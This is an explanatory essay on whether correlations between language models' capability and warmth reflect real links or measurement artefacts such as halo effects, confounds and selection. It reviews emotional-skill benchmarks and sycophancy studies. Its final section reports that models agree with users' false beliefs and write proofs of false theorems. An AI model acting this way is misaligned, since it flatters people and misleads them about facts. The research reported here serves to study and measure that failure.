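# Is the correlation between capability and warmth in language models real or an artefact of measurement?

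## What is being correlated, and what could make a correlation appear?

Tests of capability measure how well a language model does on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, while tests of warmth measure roughly how friendly and caring its replies seem. Some studies report that more capable models also score higher on warmth. Others report that warmth reduces accuracy, or that capability and warmth are unrelated.

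Most of these findings are correlations, expressed as numbers between −1 and 1. A correlation is positive when models that score high on one quality tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on it, and near zero when neither pattern holds. It doesn't show whether the two qualities are linked in the models themselves or only appear linked because of the people, AI judges and test questions that produced the scores.

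### Capability, warmth and three near neighbours

The usual definition of warmth comes from social psychology. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) argues that people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group want to know what the others intend and how able they are to carry it out. It calls perceived good intent warmth and perceived ability competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) lists friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy under competence.

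*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) applies the idea to language models. By its definition, a model is warm to the extent that people who read its replies come away thinking that it means well and is friendly, sociable and worthy of trust. A model can be warm in this sense without having any intentions.

Capability differs from competence in the psychologists' sense, because competence is also a perception. *Building our Social World* (Huzoaica, 2026) summarises recent work that splits competence into ability and assertiveness, and assertiveness has little to do with being right. A model that gives a wrong date in a firm tone may seem competent to readers but still lose the mark on a history test.

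Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the difference between warmth and capability with a user who feels down about everything and believes that the Earth is flat. A warm reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Another reply, correct but much cooler, says that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The same example can also illustrate the other three qualities.

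Emotional skill is how well a model understands feelings and social situations. A model can have this skill without being warm. For example, the reply "You are low today and want someone to agree with you. The Earth is a sphere." is probably an accurate reading of the user, but hardly anyone would find it kind. In many tests of emotional skill, the model picks the feeling a character in a story most likely has, and its choice is marked against a key. Such a test is close to a capability test, so a correlation between the two is to be expected and is little evidence about warmth.

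Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. The reply "Correct. The Earth is flat." is sycophantic but not warm. Ibrahim and colleagues use a narrower definition, outputs that affirm a user's stated belief regardless of correctness. They measure this by adding a wrong belief to a question and checking whether the answer shifts towards it. Warmth and sycophancy can overlap before anybody collects data. Ibrahim and colleagues used validating language, among other features, to make replies warmer, and the same sentence may well earn points for warmth under one rubric (the written list of criteria that a judge scores against) and count as sycophantic under another.

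Rated helpfulness is the overall mark that a user or judge gives a reply for being useful. It is the least clear of the five measures because it mixes warmth and capability. Helpfulness is on the warmth side of the psychologists' list, but a user who asks for a fact and gets it will also call the reply helpful. The rating can also differ from accuracy. A guide to proving the Earth flat could earn a high mark from the person who wanted it and still fail any test of fact. Ibrahim and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on human preferences raised perceived helpfulness and lowered factual accuracy. A user's fondness for a model is also different from a warmth rating. Fiske and colleagues warned in 2002 against confusing the warmth that people attribute to someone with the warmth that they feel towards them.

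### What "artefact" can mean when the quality is a perception

On this definition, warmth is an effect on users. If people who get a correct answer feel that the model wished them well, then the correct answer was warmer for them. A rater's impression, though subjective, is therefore part of what researchers are trying to measure.

A correlation is an artefact to the extent that it belongs to one instrument or one panel of raters, and would vanish if researchers switched to another that measures the same quality equally well. For example, raters might score replies as friendlier because they see a famous model's name above them, while people who use the same model in an unbranded app would not get that impression. Or an AI judge (a language model that scores other models' replies) might give extra warmth marks to longer replies, even though readers find them no kinder.

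A harder case is a specialist who sees that a medical answer is wrong, dislikes the reply for that reason, and also rates it as less friendly. A patient who could not spot the mistake might have felt cared for. The specialist's rating is sincere and describes warmth as specialists perceive it, but it underestimates how warm the model seems to patients. Because the specialist lowers the warmth rating when an answer is wrong, the ratings create a positive correlation between warmth and accuracy.

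So it matters whose perception a study needs, and it helps to measure it in more than one way. Ibrahim and colleagues used a text statistic alongside human ratings. It compares how probable a passage is, according to the small language model GPT-2, after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". The statistic may have other faults, but a rater's approval of a correct reply can't inflate it. A study can also split warmth into parts. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, collected separate ratings of trust, sociability and competence for more than 1,600 pairs of a social media sentence and the person or group it is about. The reply that agrees about the flat Earth would presumably score high on sociability but, with an informed reader, low on trust, a difference that a single warmth score would hide.

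### Five explanations of a correlation

The correlation could be due to chance. If two qualities are unrelated, a sample of ten models will still show a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and many comparisons don't include many more models than that. If the correlation is too strong to attribute to chance, five explanations remain, and several can be true at once.

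Capability and warmth may depend on the same capacity. Working out what a person knows and wants helps a model solve a word problem about that person and also helps it reply considerately. If training damaged that capacity, both scores should fall. People who call the correlation real usually have this explanation in mind.

Factors outside the model, such as its release date and its developer's budget, can affect both capability and warmth. Newer models tend to be larger, and a developer that can afford more computing power can also afford staff to polish the tone of replies, though it could pay for either without the other. If release date correlates at 0.8 with capability and at 0.6 with warmth, and nothing else connects them, then capability and warmth will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be about zero.

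One quality may also affect the other. A capable model can use what the user mentioned ten messages ago, and people may take this for attentiveness. Warmth can also lower accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned that warm phrasing in human writing often goes together with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns the phrasing may learn the avoidance too. Their warmth-training experiments are based on this idea.

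Errors in the rubric or the rater can also produce a correlation. If two scores each add up five unrelated items of equal variance, and one item, such as "addresses what the user needs", appears in both, the scores will correlate at 0.20 because they share a fifth of their content. Raters may also assume that warmth and capability go together, or that they conflict, and it isn't obvious which they would assume about AI. Fiske and colleagues report that warmth and competence often correlate positively, though modestly, when people judge individuals, and often negatively when people judge social groups. A rater who treats a chatbot as an individual might therefore push the correlation up, while one who thinks of "AI" as a group of clever, cold outsiders might push it down.

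Selection can create a correlation even when every score is accurate. If models that are capable and warm, capable and cold, weak and warm, and weak and cold are equally common, the correlation between capability and warmth is zero. But if a leaderboard leaves out the weak, warm models because they are cheap companion apps that nobody submits, the remaining three kinds show a correlation of +0.50. If the weak, cold models are missing instead, because developers don't release them, the correlation is −0.50. The choice of test items can also distort the correlation, as when an "empathy" test consists mainly of long puzzles about who knows what, which also test reasoning.

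Since some of these push up and others push down, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that none of them is at work.

### The halo effect and its arithmetic

The halo effect, the best-known rater error, occurs when a general impression of someone, or a view of one quality, influences the scores for other qualities. The name goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). The early handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets on an army scale, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. Clever cadets might lead well, but it is much harder to believe that intelligence and physique are so closely related. The natural suspicion is that the judge formed an overall opinion of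 each cadet and scored accordingly.

A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Let W be how warm a language model really seems to its users and C how competent it really is, and suppose that the two are unrelated and that each has variance 1 (variance is the usual measure of spread). A rater forms a general impression H of each language model, with variance v and no relation to W or C, and adds it to both scores:

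- warmth rating = W + H
- competence rating = C + H

H is the only thing that the two ratings share, so their covariance is v. Each rating has variance 1 + v. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives

correlation = v / (1 + v).

Ratings of two unrelated qualities correlate at 0.20 when v = 0.25, at 0.50 when v = 1 (the impression varies as much as each quality does), and at 0.75 when v = 3. If intelligence and physique were unrelated among Thorndike's cadets, a correlation of 0.51 would require v to be about 1.04, meaning that the judge's overall opinion of a cadet affected each rating about as much as the quality being rated.

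If the true correlation between the qualities is r, the ratings correlate at (r + v) / (1 + v). When v = 1, for example, a true correlation of −0.30 appears as +0.35. A rater's general impression, if strong enough, can therefore make a negative correlation look positive.

Averaging over raters helps only against impressions that differ from rater to rater. If n raters form independent impressions, the variance of the average impression is v/n and the false correlation falls to v / (n + v), which is 0.09 for v = 1 and ten raters. Averaging does not remove an impression that all the raters share, for instance because they have all heard that a certain model is the best. A single AI judge that scores every model is like Thorndike's one officer, because there are no other raters to average over.

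Solomonson and Lance (1997) offer some support for adding the same impression to every score. They found that raters' general impressions affected the different qualities about equally, however strongly those qualities were really correlated. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* describes an experiment that is also consistent with this. People rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between qualities varied widely, but the correlations in their ratings changed little, and only extreme differences in the real correlations produced reliable differences in the observed ones. In the formula, observed correlations move by 1/(1 + v) for each unit of true correlation, so a large v would produce this kind of weak response.

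Other results fit the formula less well. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, found that raters' assumptions about which traits occur together biased the correlations by a roughly constant amount at every level of actual correlation. In the formula, the bias shrinks as the true correlation rises, from 0.50 at r = 0 to 0.20 at r = 0.60 when v = 1. But Berman and Kenny studied beliefs about traits, and a belief that friendly people are clever may work differently from liking a particular person. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, set out a more basic alternative, in which the general impression is the perception of how the traits relate to one another, not something added to them. In the well-known summary of Asch's results, an intelligent person is wise if warm and sly if cold. If Asch's alternative is right, "intelligent" means something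 different in each case, and there is no fixed H to subtract. The formula is best taken as a rough guide to how much correlation an impression can create.

A high correlation between ratings also can't diagnose halo error, because the rated qualities may really be correlated. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found four different statistics in use as measures of halo, including high correlations between the rated qualities and a factor analysis (a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many scores) in which one factor accounts for most of the variation. But a researcher would also expect one dominant factor if language models had a single shared capacity, so a result that counts as rater error in research on ratings would count as a discovery in research on language models. The review *Nature and consequences of halo error* proposed a moratorium on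 using halo statistics as outcome measures in applied research, partly because true and illusory halo were so hard to distinguish.

*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a study in which people looked at photographs of students and rated their attractiveness and expected academic performance. The two ratings correlated highly, but attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual grades. For language models, the answer key is the outside criterion that grades were in that study, which is a good reason to measure capability with a key rather than by perceived competence.

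Scoring capability against an answer key does not completely remove the halo effect, because raters who can see that an answer is right may rate it as warmer. Let the warmth rating be W + bC, where C is now capability as measured by the key and b is the size of this effect. Warmth ratings and capability then correlate at b / √(1 + b²), even though W and C are unrelated. If b = 0.5, the correlation is 0.45. As with the specialists and patients, the correlation is an artefact if ordinary users would not have noticed that the answer was right.

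### Between models and within a model

A between-model correlation is calculated across different models, with one pair of scores for each. A within-model effect is the change in one quality when somebody changes the other in the same model, by further training or by a different prompt (the instructions the model receives). The two can have opposite signs. Here are three invented models, with warmth on a seven-point scale and accuracy in per cent, before and after a prompt that asks for a warmer tone.

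| Model | Warmth and accuracy before | Warmth and accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 60 | 5, 57 |
| B | 5, 75 | 6, 72 |
| C | 6, 90 | 7, 87 |

Across all six points, warmth and accuracy correlate at 0.78, even though every model lost three points of accuracy when the prompt made it warmer. The models differ from one another by up to 30 points, for whatever reason, and the prompt changes each by only three, so the differences between models largely determine the overall correlation. A developer who relied on that correlation and made model B warmer to improve its accuracy would get worse answers. The three-point loss also doesn't show that warmer models are less accurate than colder ones, since the warmest model in each column is the most accurate.

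The 0.78 combines a correlation between models with one within models. The three models' average scores correlate at +1, while the deviations of each model's scores from its own average correlate at −1. Studies that pool several prompts and several models in one chart report a figure in between, which depends on how many prompts they tried and how strong those prompts were. Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is, since the example has six points but only three models.

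The five explanations apply differently to correlations between models and effects within one model. Release date and training budget stay fixed when a researcher changes only the prompt, so common causes like these can produce a correlation between models but not an effect within one. The same is true of the choice of which models to include. A direct effect of warmth on accuracy should show up within a model, where differences in size and budget cannot hide it. Rater error can affect both kinds of evidence, because a judge who likes the warmer reply may also score it as more competent, so a prompt can appear to improve an ability it did not change.

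## Do more capable models score higher on empathy and warmth?

More capable models usually score higher on tests of emotional skill. Measures of how warmly models respond have not shown this pattern so far, but there are few such measures and most have serious flaws. Both kinds of test are called things like "empathy" and "emotional intelligence", which partly explains why published findings seem to contradict one another.

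### A reading test about feelings

The strongest correlation comes from the first version of EQ-Bench, a test of emotional skill. Paech (2023) gave language models 60 questions in English, each asking the model to read a dialogue and predict how intensely a character feels several emotions. Models scored higher the closer their predictions were to an answer key that Paech set himself. The scores correlated at 0.97 with those on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects, so MMLU scores could predict about 94% of the variance in EQ-Bench scores. Paech's results list both scores for 16 models.

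Suppose a woman in one of these dialogues tells her brother that she has sold their late father's car, and he answers, "Well, it was yours to sell." The model has to rate how angry, hurt, relieved and amused he is. This requires keeping track of who owned the car, recognising that the reply is curt, distinguishing "hurt" from "angry", and returning the ratings in the required format. A model that reads well will do well on all of this, and reading well also raises MMLU scores. The test doesn't score the model's own manner, so the correlation of 0.97 would appear whether or not capable models behave warmly.

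Paech took the result as a sign that EQ-Bench may capture "similar aspects of broad intelligence". That seems right, but it is unclear whether the test also measures a distinct emotional skill. EQ-Bench scores correlated only weakly with scores on SECEU, an earlier test in which models also rate the intensity of characters' feelings. If both tests measured such a skill, their scores should agree with each other at least as well as either agrees with scores on a general knowledge exam.

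The 0.97 also depends on how different the 16 models were. They ranged from small open models to GPT-4, and almost any two tests of text comprehension will agree about a range that wide. If r is the correlation in a varied sample, and the spread of capability shrinks to a fraction u of what it was while the scatter around the trend stays the same, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

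With r = 0.97 and u = 1/5, the correlation falls to 0.62. This matters for anyone choosing among the best current models, because their capability scores are close. In Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the top three models on a general capability index came from three different developers and were within three points of one another.

### Emotional skill in conversation

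Later versions of EQ-Bench test what models write to real or simulated people. EQ-Bench 3 contains 45 scenarios, most of them three turns long, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*. Many are role-plays about matters such as parenting, a quarrel between partners or tension at work, in which the model writes what it and the others think and feel before replying. In other scenarios, it reads a transcript and analyses the people in it. An AI judge, by default Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the responses of two models at a time, and many such comparisons produce an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess.

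The judge compares the models on eight criteria. Some, such as depth of insight and emotional reasoning, are close to capability. Others concern the reply itself, such as demonstrated empathy and whether the model validates or challenges the user as the scene requires. The official EQ-Bench site also has a "Warm" column, defined as a "friendly, kind, and approachable tone", and columns for assertiveness, moralising and other style traits, but none of these count towards the rating. A perceptive but cold model could therefore rank near the top, although it would probably do worse on demonstrated empathy. So a correlation between capability and the EQ-Bench 3 rating is mainly evidence about emotional skill, and only partly about manner.

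One pair of models suggests that extra reasoning does little for this rating, though it usually helps a great deal with mathematics and code. LLM Stats lists xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1585 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, at 1586. The one-point gap is negligible, since the 95 per cent interval for a model in the EQ-Bench repository's example run is about 70 Elo points wide. But this is only one pair from one developer, and the scenarios already require every model to write out its thoughts, so the non-thinking version may have had much of the same benefit.

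In EQ-Bench 4, a model holds 16-turn conversations with synthetic personas, and three AI judges, rather than one, score the conversations. Fourteen models are on both its leaderboard and the Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. This count treats Grok 4.3 and its beta version, the one in the index, as the same model. The two sets of ranks correlate at about 0.88. With so few models the uncertainty is wide, from roughly 0.65 to 0.96, but a correlation this high would very rarely occur by chance. The link with capability remained when the test changed from reading to long conversations.

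The reason for the link is less clear. Capable models may just be better at keeping track of a 16-turn conversation. Release date could also be a common cause, since Anthropic's Opus models score higher on Epoch AI's index with every release, from 143.1 for Opus 4 in May 2025 to 158.3 for Opus 4.8 a year later. Another possibility is that the AI judges prefer the way newer models write.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems because the people in the conversations supply the answer key. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with undisclosed language models about topics such as money, friends and politics. After each conversation, they reviewed it turn by turn, marked what they had felt, answered questions about how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave, and wrote the reply they would have preferred. Eleven models,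 some of which may also have taken part in the conversations, then read them and tried to predict these answers. A composite score combines the predictions.

Eight of the 11 models are also in Epoch AI's index. The composite scores in the table come from the benchmark's online *Analysis* and are medians over the 200 conversations.

| Model | Epoch AI index | AttuneBench composite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 53.8 |
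| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 50.2 |
| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 49.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 53.2 |

The ranks correlate at about 0.5. With eight models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.74 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The result also depends heavily on Haiku, which is the least capable of the eight but ranks fourth on AttuneBench. Without Haiku, the correlation rises to about 0.67. These results are compatible with either a strong link or no link.

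The separate tasks are more informative than the composite. In one, a model predicts how the participant would rank three versions of a reply. A score of +1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would give, and −1 is the exact reverse. Opus 4.7 averaged +0.34 and GPT-5.4 averaged −0.14. General capability doesn't explain this gap, because the two are only a tenth of a point apart on Epoch AI's index. In another task, models predicted how participants had rated the emotional intelligence of the model they had talked to. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, came first with 81.6 per cent, and Sonnet 4.6 came last with 69.8. When models had to name the participant's exact emotion, the choice of model explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in scores.

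Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models consists of separable abilities, because the rankings on these tasks are largely independent. If so, a correlation between capability and "emotional intelligence" depends on which abilities a benchmark includes. With only eleven participants, though, some of the disagreement between tasks must be noise.

*AttuneBench* also includes one score from an AI judge, Mistral Large, which graded the replies that each model drafted. The choice of model explained about 30 per cent of the variation in this score, and Qwen scored far below the rest. The models differ most on this AI-judged score, which is a little worrying because the correlation of 0.88 for EQ-Bench 4 also relies on AI judges.

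### Warm manner

None of these benchmarks ranks models by how warm they seem. *The silicon service spectrum* (Hernandez and Chekili, 2024) comes closest. It examined 17 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It used 22,056 votes on English conversations from April and May 2023. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, but also many small open models that are now obsolete, such as Dolly and Alpaca.

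Hernandez and Chekili measured competence by models' scores on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They measured warmth with ten scores computed from the models' replies. Some came from text classifiers, which estimate how polite, caring, grateful, joyful or optimistic a passage is, and others from counts of words that express positive emotion or a wish for company. Like the text statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues used, these scores don't depend on a rater's approval of correct answers, but they also don't measure what the visitors felt. The politeness classifier was trained on requests between Wikipedia editors and the emotion classifier on Reddit comments, neither of which is much like a chatbot's explanation of a recipe.

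Warmth and competence correlated at −0.25 across 17 models, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to +0.26. Hernandez and Chekili nevertheless report in their abstract that default warmth is highest in models of moderate competence and lower in both the most and least competent. People cite the study for this result, but the evidence for it is weak.

One problem is that the regression predicts competence from warmth and the square of warmth, so its significant result means that competence peaks at moderate warmth, not that warmth peaks at moderate competence. The regression also appears to use the models' positions on a map rather than their original scores. Hernandez and Chekili drew this map from the votes using multidimensional scaling, which places two models close together if neither beats the other often, and then rotated it to line up with warmth and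 competence. This method is known to bend a simple ranking into an arch when large differences reach an upper limit. There is a limit here because no model can win more than 100 per cent of its contests. A curve on the map may therefore have little to do with warmth.

In the study's published scores, the peak in warmth among mid-competence models depends on one model, Google's PaLM 2. When each of the ten warmth scores is standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the ten are averaged, the five most competent models have a mean warmth of −0.26, the middle six +0.16 and the bottom six +0.06, which resembles the curve in the abstract. But PaLM 2, in the middle group, scores +1.47, while no other model in the study scores above +0.45. Without PaLM 2, the middle group's mean falls to −0.11, below that of the bottom group.

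The separate warmth scores also differ in how they relate to competence. By the same method, caring correlates with competence at about +0.3 across the 17 models, and gratitude at about −0.3. GPT-4 ranks second for caring and last for gratitude. The sample is too small to distinguish either correlation from zero, but a researcher who had picked only one of these classifiers could have reported a positive or a negative trend from the same replies. The competence scores are also open to doubt, since the cheaper Claude Instant scores higher than the full Claude on all six benchmarks.

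*HeartBench* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is newer and scores warmth separately. It has 296 test cases in Chinese, based on counselling sessions, books and material from the web. The cases are conversations of up to nine turns about topics such as family, work and love. Each case has its own yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply acknowledges the user's guilt. The 2,818 criteria cover 15 abilities, including warmth, curiosity, humour and moral reasoning. Replies that lecture the user ("You must...") score low on warmth, while those that invite the user to say more score higher.

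The scoring formula limits the reward for piling up comforting phrases. If raw is the number of points that a reply earns for an ability, and min and max are the lowest and highest possible, the score is

ln(raw − min + 1) / ln(max − min + 1).

On a scale from 0 to 15, a reply with three points gets half marks, because ln 4 is half of ln 16. The remaining 12 points together add only as much to the score as the first three. A long reply can still score higher than a short one, but by much less than in a simple count.

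Among the 13 models, Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, did especially well on warmth and on reacting to emotions. GPT-5 scored 69 for morality but only 16 for verbal expression, and Liu and colleagues describe its replies as long, didactic and short of the warmth that counselling needs. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150.0 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, a close relative of the model in HeartBench, at about 145. The more capable model therefore seems less warm, but the HeartBench figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 deserve little weight until somebody clears up an inconsistency in the paper. A footnote describes the two models as "placeholders for analysis, based on expected performance trajectories", while the main text presents their scores as results.

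The ranking also depends on which cases are used. On the 84 hardest ones, Gemini 3 Pro dropped from second place to eighth and Qwen3-235B from first to fifth, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. These ranks combine all the abilities, so they don't show that the models' order on warmth changed. But they make it hard to describe a model's social ability without specifying the conversations tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge and had helped to write the criteria. It agreed with the majority of human experts on 87 per cent of the criteria that both had marked. That is reassuring about the average mark, but it doesn't show whether the judge marked its own replies more leniently.

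Liu and colleagues conclude that such human-like intelligence does not emerge from scaling up cognitive ability and needs its own training. They may well be right, but they did not compute a correlation between HeartBench and any test of capability. Because two of the 13 models are in doubt, the contrast between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 in *AttuneBench* is probably better evidence for their view, though it concerns emotional skill.

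Another approach is to give models a questionnaire made for people. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate how often statements about sharing and responding to others' feelings are true of them. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while the small models TinyLlama, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B scored zero. Groups of students and adolescents averaged about 40 to 45. From these scores, empathy appears to grow with capability but remain far below the human level.

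The scores of zero make this hard to believe. The questionnaire normally has 16 items worth 0 to 4 points each, and half of them are worded in reverse, so a respondent who answers "never" to every item scores 32. To score zero, a model would have to give the least empathetic answer to every item, switching between "never" and "always" as the wording changed. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, was probably not that consistent and more likely scored zero because it gave no usable answers. Copilot, Microsoft's far more capable assistant, also scored zero, perhaps because it declined to answer questions about feelings on the grounds that it has none. If so, the scores mostly show which models completed the questionnaire.

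### The same contrast in people

Psychologists have found that general intelligence relates differently to emotional skill than to warmth. They can measure emotional skill as ability-based emotional intelligence, using problems about feelings that are scored against an answer key. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, gave students a test of this kind along with a battery of conventional ability tests. The results fitted a model in which emotional intelligence is a broad ability alongside others such as reasoning and verbal knowledge, and like them is closely related to general intelligence.

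The closest human counterpart to warmth is agreeableness, the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative. In *Meta-Analytic Relations Between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined a century of research covering millions of people and found almost no correlation between general intelligence and agreeableness as a whole. Intelligent people are, however, better than others at working out how someone feels.

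The results for models so far look much the same. Capability correlates with emotional skill at 0.97 and 0.88 in the two EQ-Bench comparisons, but not reliably with warm manner. If the parallel holds, we shouldn't expect each more capable model to be warmer just because it does better on tests of emotional intelligence.

But part of the human contrast may come from the instruments. Ability tests of emotional intelligence resemble intelligence tests, with written problems and right answers, whereas agreeableness is usually measured by asking people to describe themselves. Emotional intelligence also correlates much less strongly with general intelligence when people rate their own in a questionnaire. Similarly, the first EQ-Bench and MMLU both use written problems with right answers, while Hernandez and Chekili used text classifiers that have very little in common with their competence benchmarks.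 So for models, too, the difference between 0.97 and roughly zero could partly reflect how similar the two tests in each comparison are in format, and not only what they measure.

The parallel with people is also less useful for prediction because a developer can change a model's default tone with some further training or a few lines of instructions, while no one sets the agreeableness of a human population. The 17 chatbots of 2023 came from companies and university groups with very different ideas about how a chatbot should talk, and several had received hardly any training in politeness. If the developers of the most capable models all decided next year that users wanted a friendlier assistant, warmth and capability would start to correlate across models, even though greater capability had not made any of them warmer.

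## Are more capable models more or less sycophantic?

More capable models are more sycophantic on some tests and less sycophantic on others. In a comparison of 26 chat models, the more capable ones were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. In a comparison of 11 models, they were less likely to write a "proof" of a false theorem. Both correlations are negative (−0.67 and −0.68) despite these opposite findings, because the first study gives high scores to models that resist the user and the second to models that give in. The findings conflict mainly because the tests measure different behaviour. Some tests also count comforting the user as sycophancy, which ties sycophancy to warmth by definition.

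### Agreeing with the user's opinion

Much of the early evidence came from questions on which people disagree, such as political and philosophical ones. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, already agreed with the opinions users stated. Further training on human preferences neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and the studies that followed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with size in Google's PaLM models. But the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy, so size alone was not enough to produce it.

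Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the link with capability as part of a study of which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. They gave each model a single capabilities score based on its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. The score is the first principal component of these results, which is a weighted sum of the standardised results with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible.

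If there were only two benchmarks and they correlated positively, the score would be (z₁ + z₂)/√2, where z₁ and z₂ are the standardised results. A model one standard deviation above average on both gets 1.41, while a model that is above average on one and equally far below on the other gets 0. The score therefore reflects what the benchmarks have in common. Among the 26 chat models, the score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in all 12 benchmarks.

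More capable models were more sycophantic on the test used by Ren and colleagues, which measured how far a model repeats the user's preferred answer. The rank correlation between the sycophancy scores and the capabilities score was −66.8 per cent. It is negative because Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that a higher number always means a safer model, in this case a less sycophantic one. The paper lists the result under "low correlations" because it was looking for benchmarks that improve automatically with capability, and it calls anything below 40 per cent low, including negative numbers. Ignoring the sign, the correlation is about as strong as the average correlation between two of the paper's capability benchmarks, 67.5 per cent.

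The same chat models showed the opposite pattern on tests of knowledge, where capability correlated at +0.82 with recognising everyday moral norms and at +0.81 with avoiding common misconceptions. So the models that knew more about what is true and right also deferred more to the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without checking each benchmark. The distinction resembles the one between emotional skill and a warm manner.

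The result comes from one sycophancy test on models that are now old, ranging in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. The smallest models may have failed to adopt the user's view only because they didn't process it.

### False theorems and wrong hints

A more capable model should be less sycophantic when the user is wrong about something checkable, because it is more likely to notice the mistake. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this in *BrokenMath* with 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They used a language model to turn each problem into a false but plausible theorem, and a former medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined the results. For example, one problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks the model to show that the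 difference is 40, which is false. A response counts as sycophantic if the model misses the flaw and produces a proof.

GPT-5 did this on 28.5 per cent of the problems, the lowest rate among the 11 models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 70.1 per cent, the highest. The measure of capability was utility, the share of the original problems that a model solved. Utility correlated at −0.68 with the sycophancy score, where higher means more sycophantic, so more capable models tended to give in less.

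Part of this correlation must reflect mathematical ability, since a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to detect that the altered version is false. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8 per cent of the false versions when it could prove the original and 47.2 per cent when it could not. Petrov and colleagues still argue that the behaviour is sycophancy. They asked the small model Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried in 97.7 per cent of cases. This shows that the request determines what the model attempts, but not that the model knew which statement was false, because a model that attempts any proof it is asked for would behave the same way.

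Their figures for solved problems are better evidence. On proof problems that a model could solve in their original form, sycophancy rates still correlate with utility at about −0.62 across the 11 models. The comparison is rough because each model solved a different set of problems, but inability to solve them doesn't seem to fully explain the correlation.

DeepSeek-V3.1 supports the same conclusion. It solved 48.7 per cent of the original problems, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but accepted nearly twice as many false theorems. When Petrov and colleagues told it to check whether a problem was correct before attempting it, its sycophancy rate fell by 34.4 points, which put it among the best models, even though the instruction added no mathematical knowledge. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the correlation across the other ten models is about −0.88.

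*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) found that whether a weaker or a stronger model is more sycophantic can depend on the difficulty of the problems. Chang added a wrong hint to school mathematics word problems, in which the user claimed to have worked out the answer, and measured how often a model gave the hinted number. On the 100 longest problems, with both models instructed to reject hints, the older GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted number, while GPT-5.1 did so 8 per cent of the time. On a broader and easier set of 500 problems, Chang reports rates of 24 to 32 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

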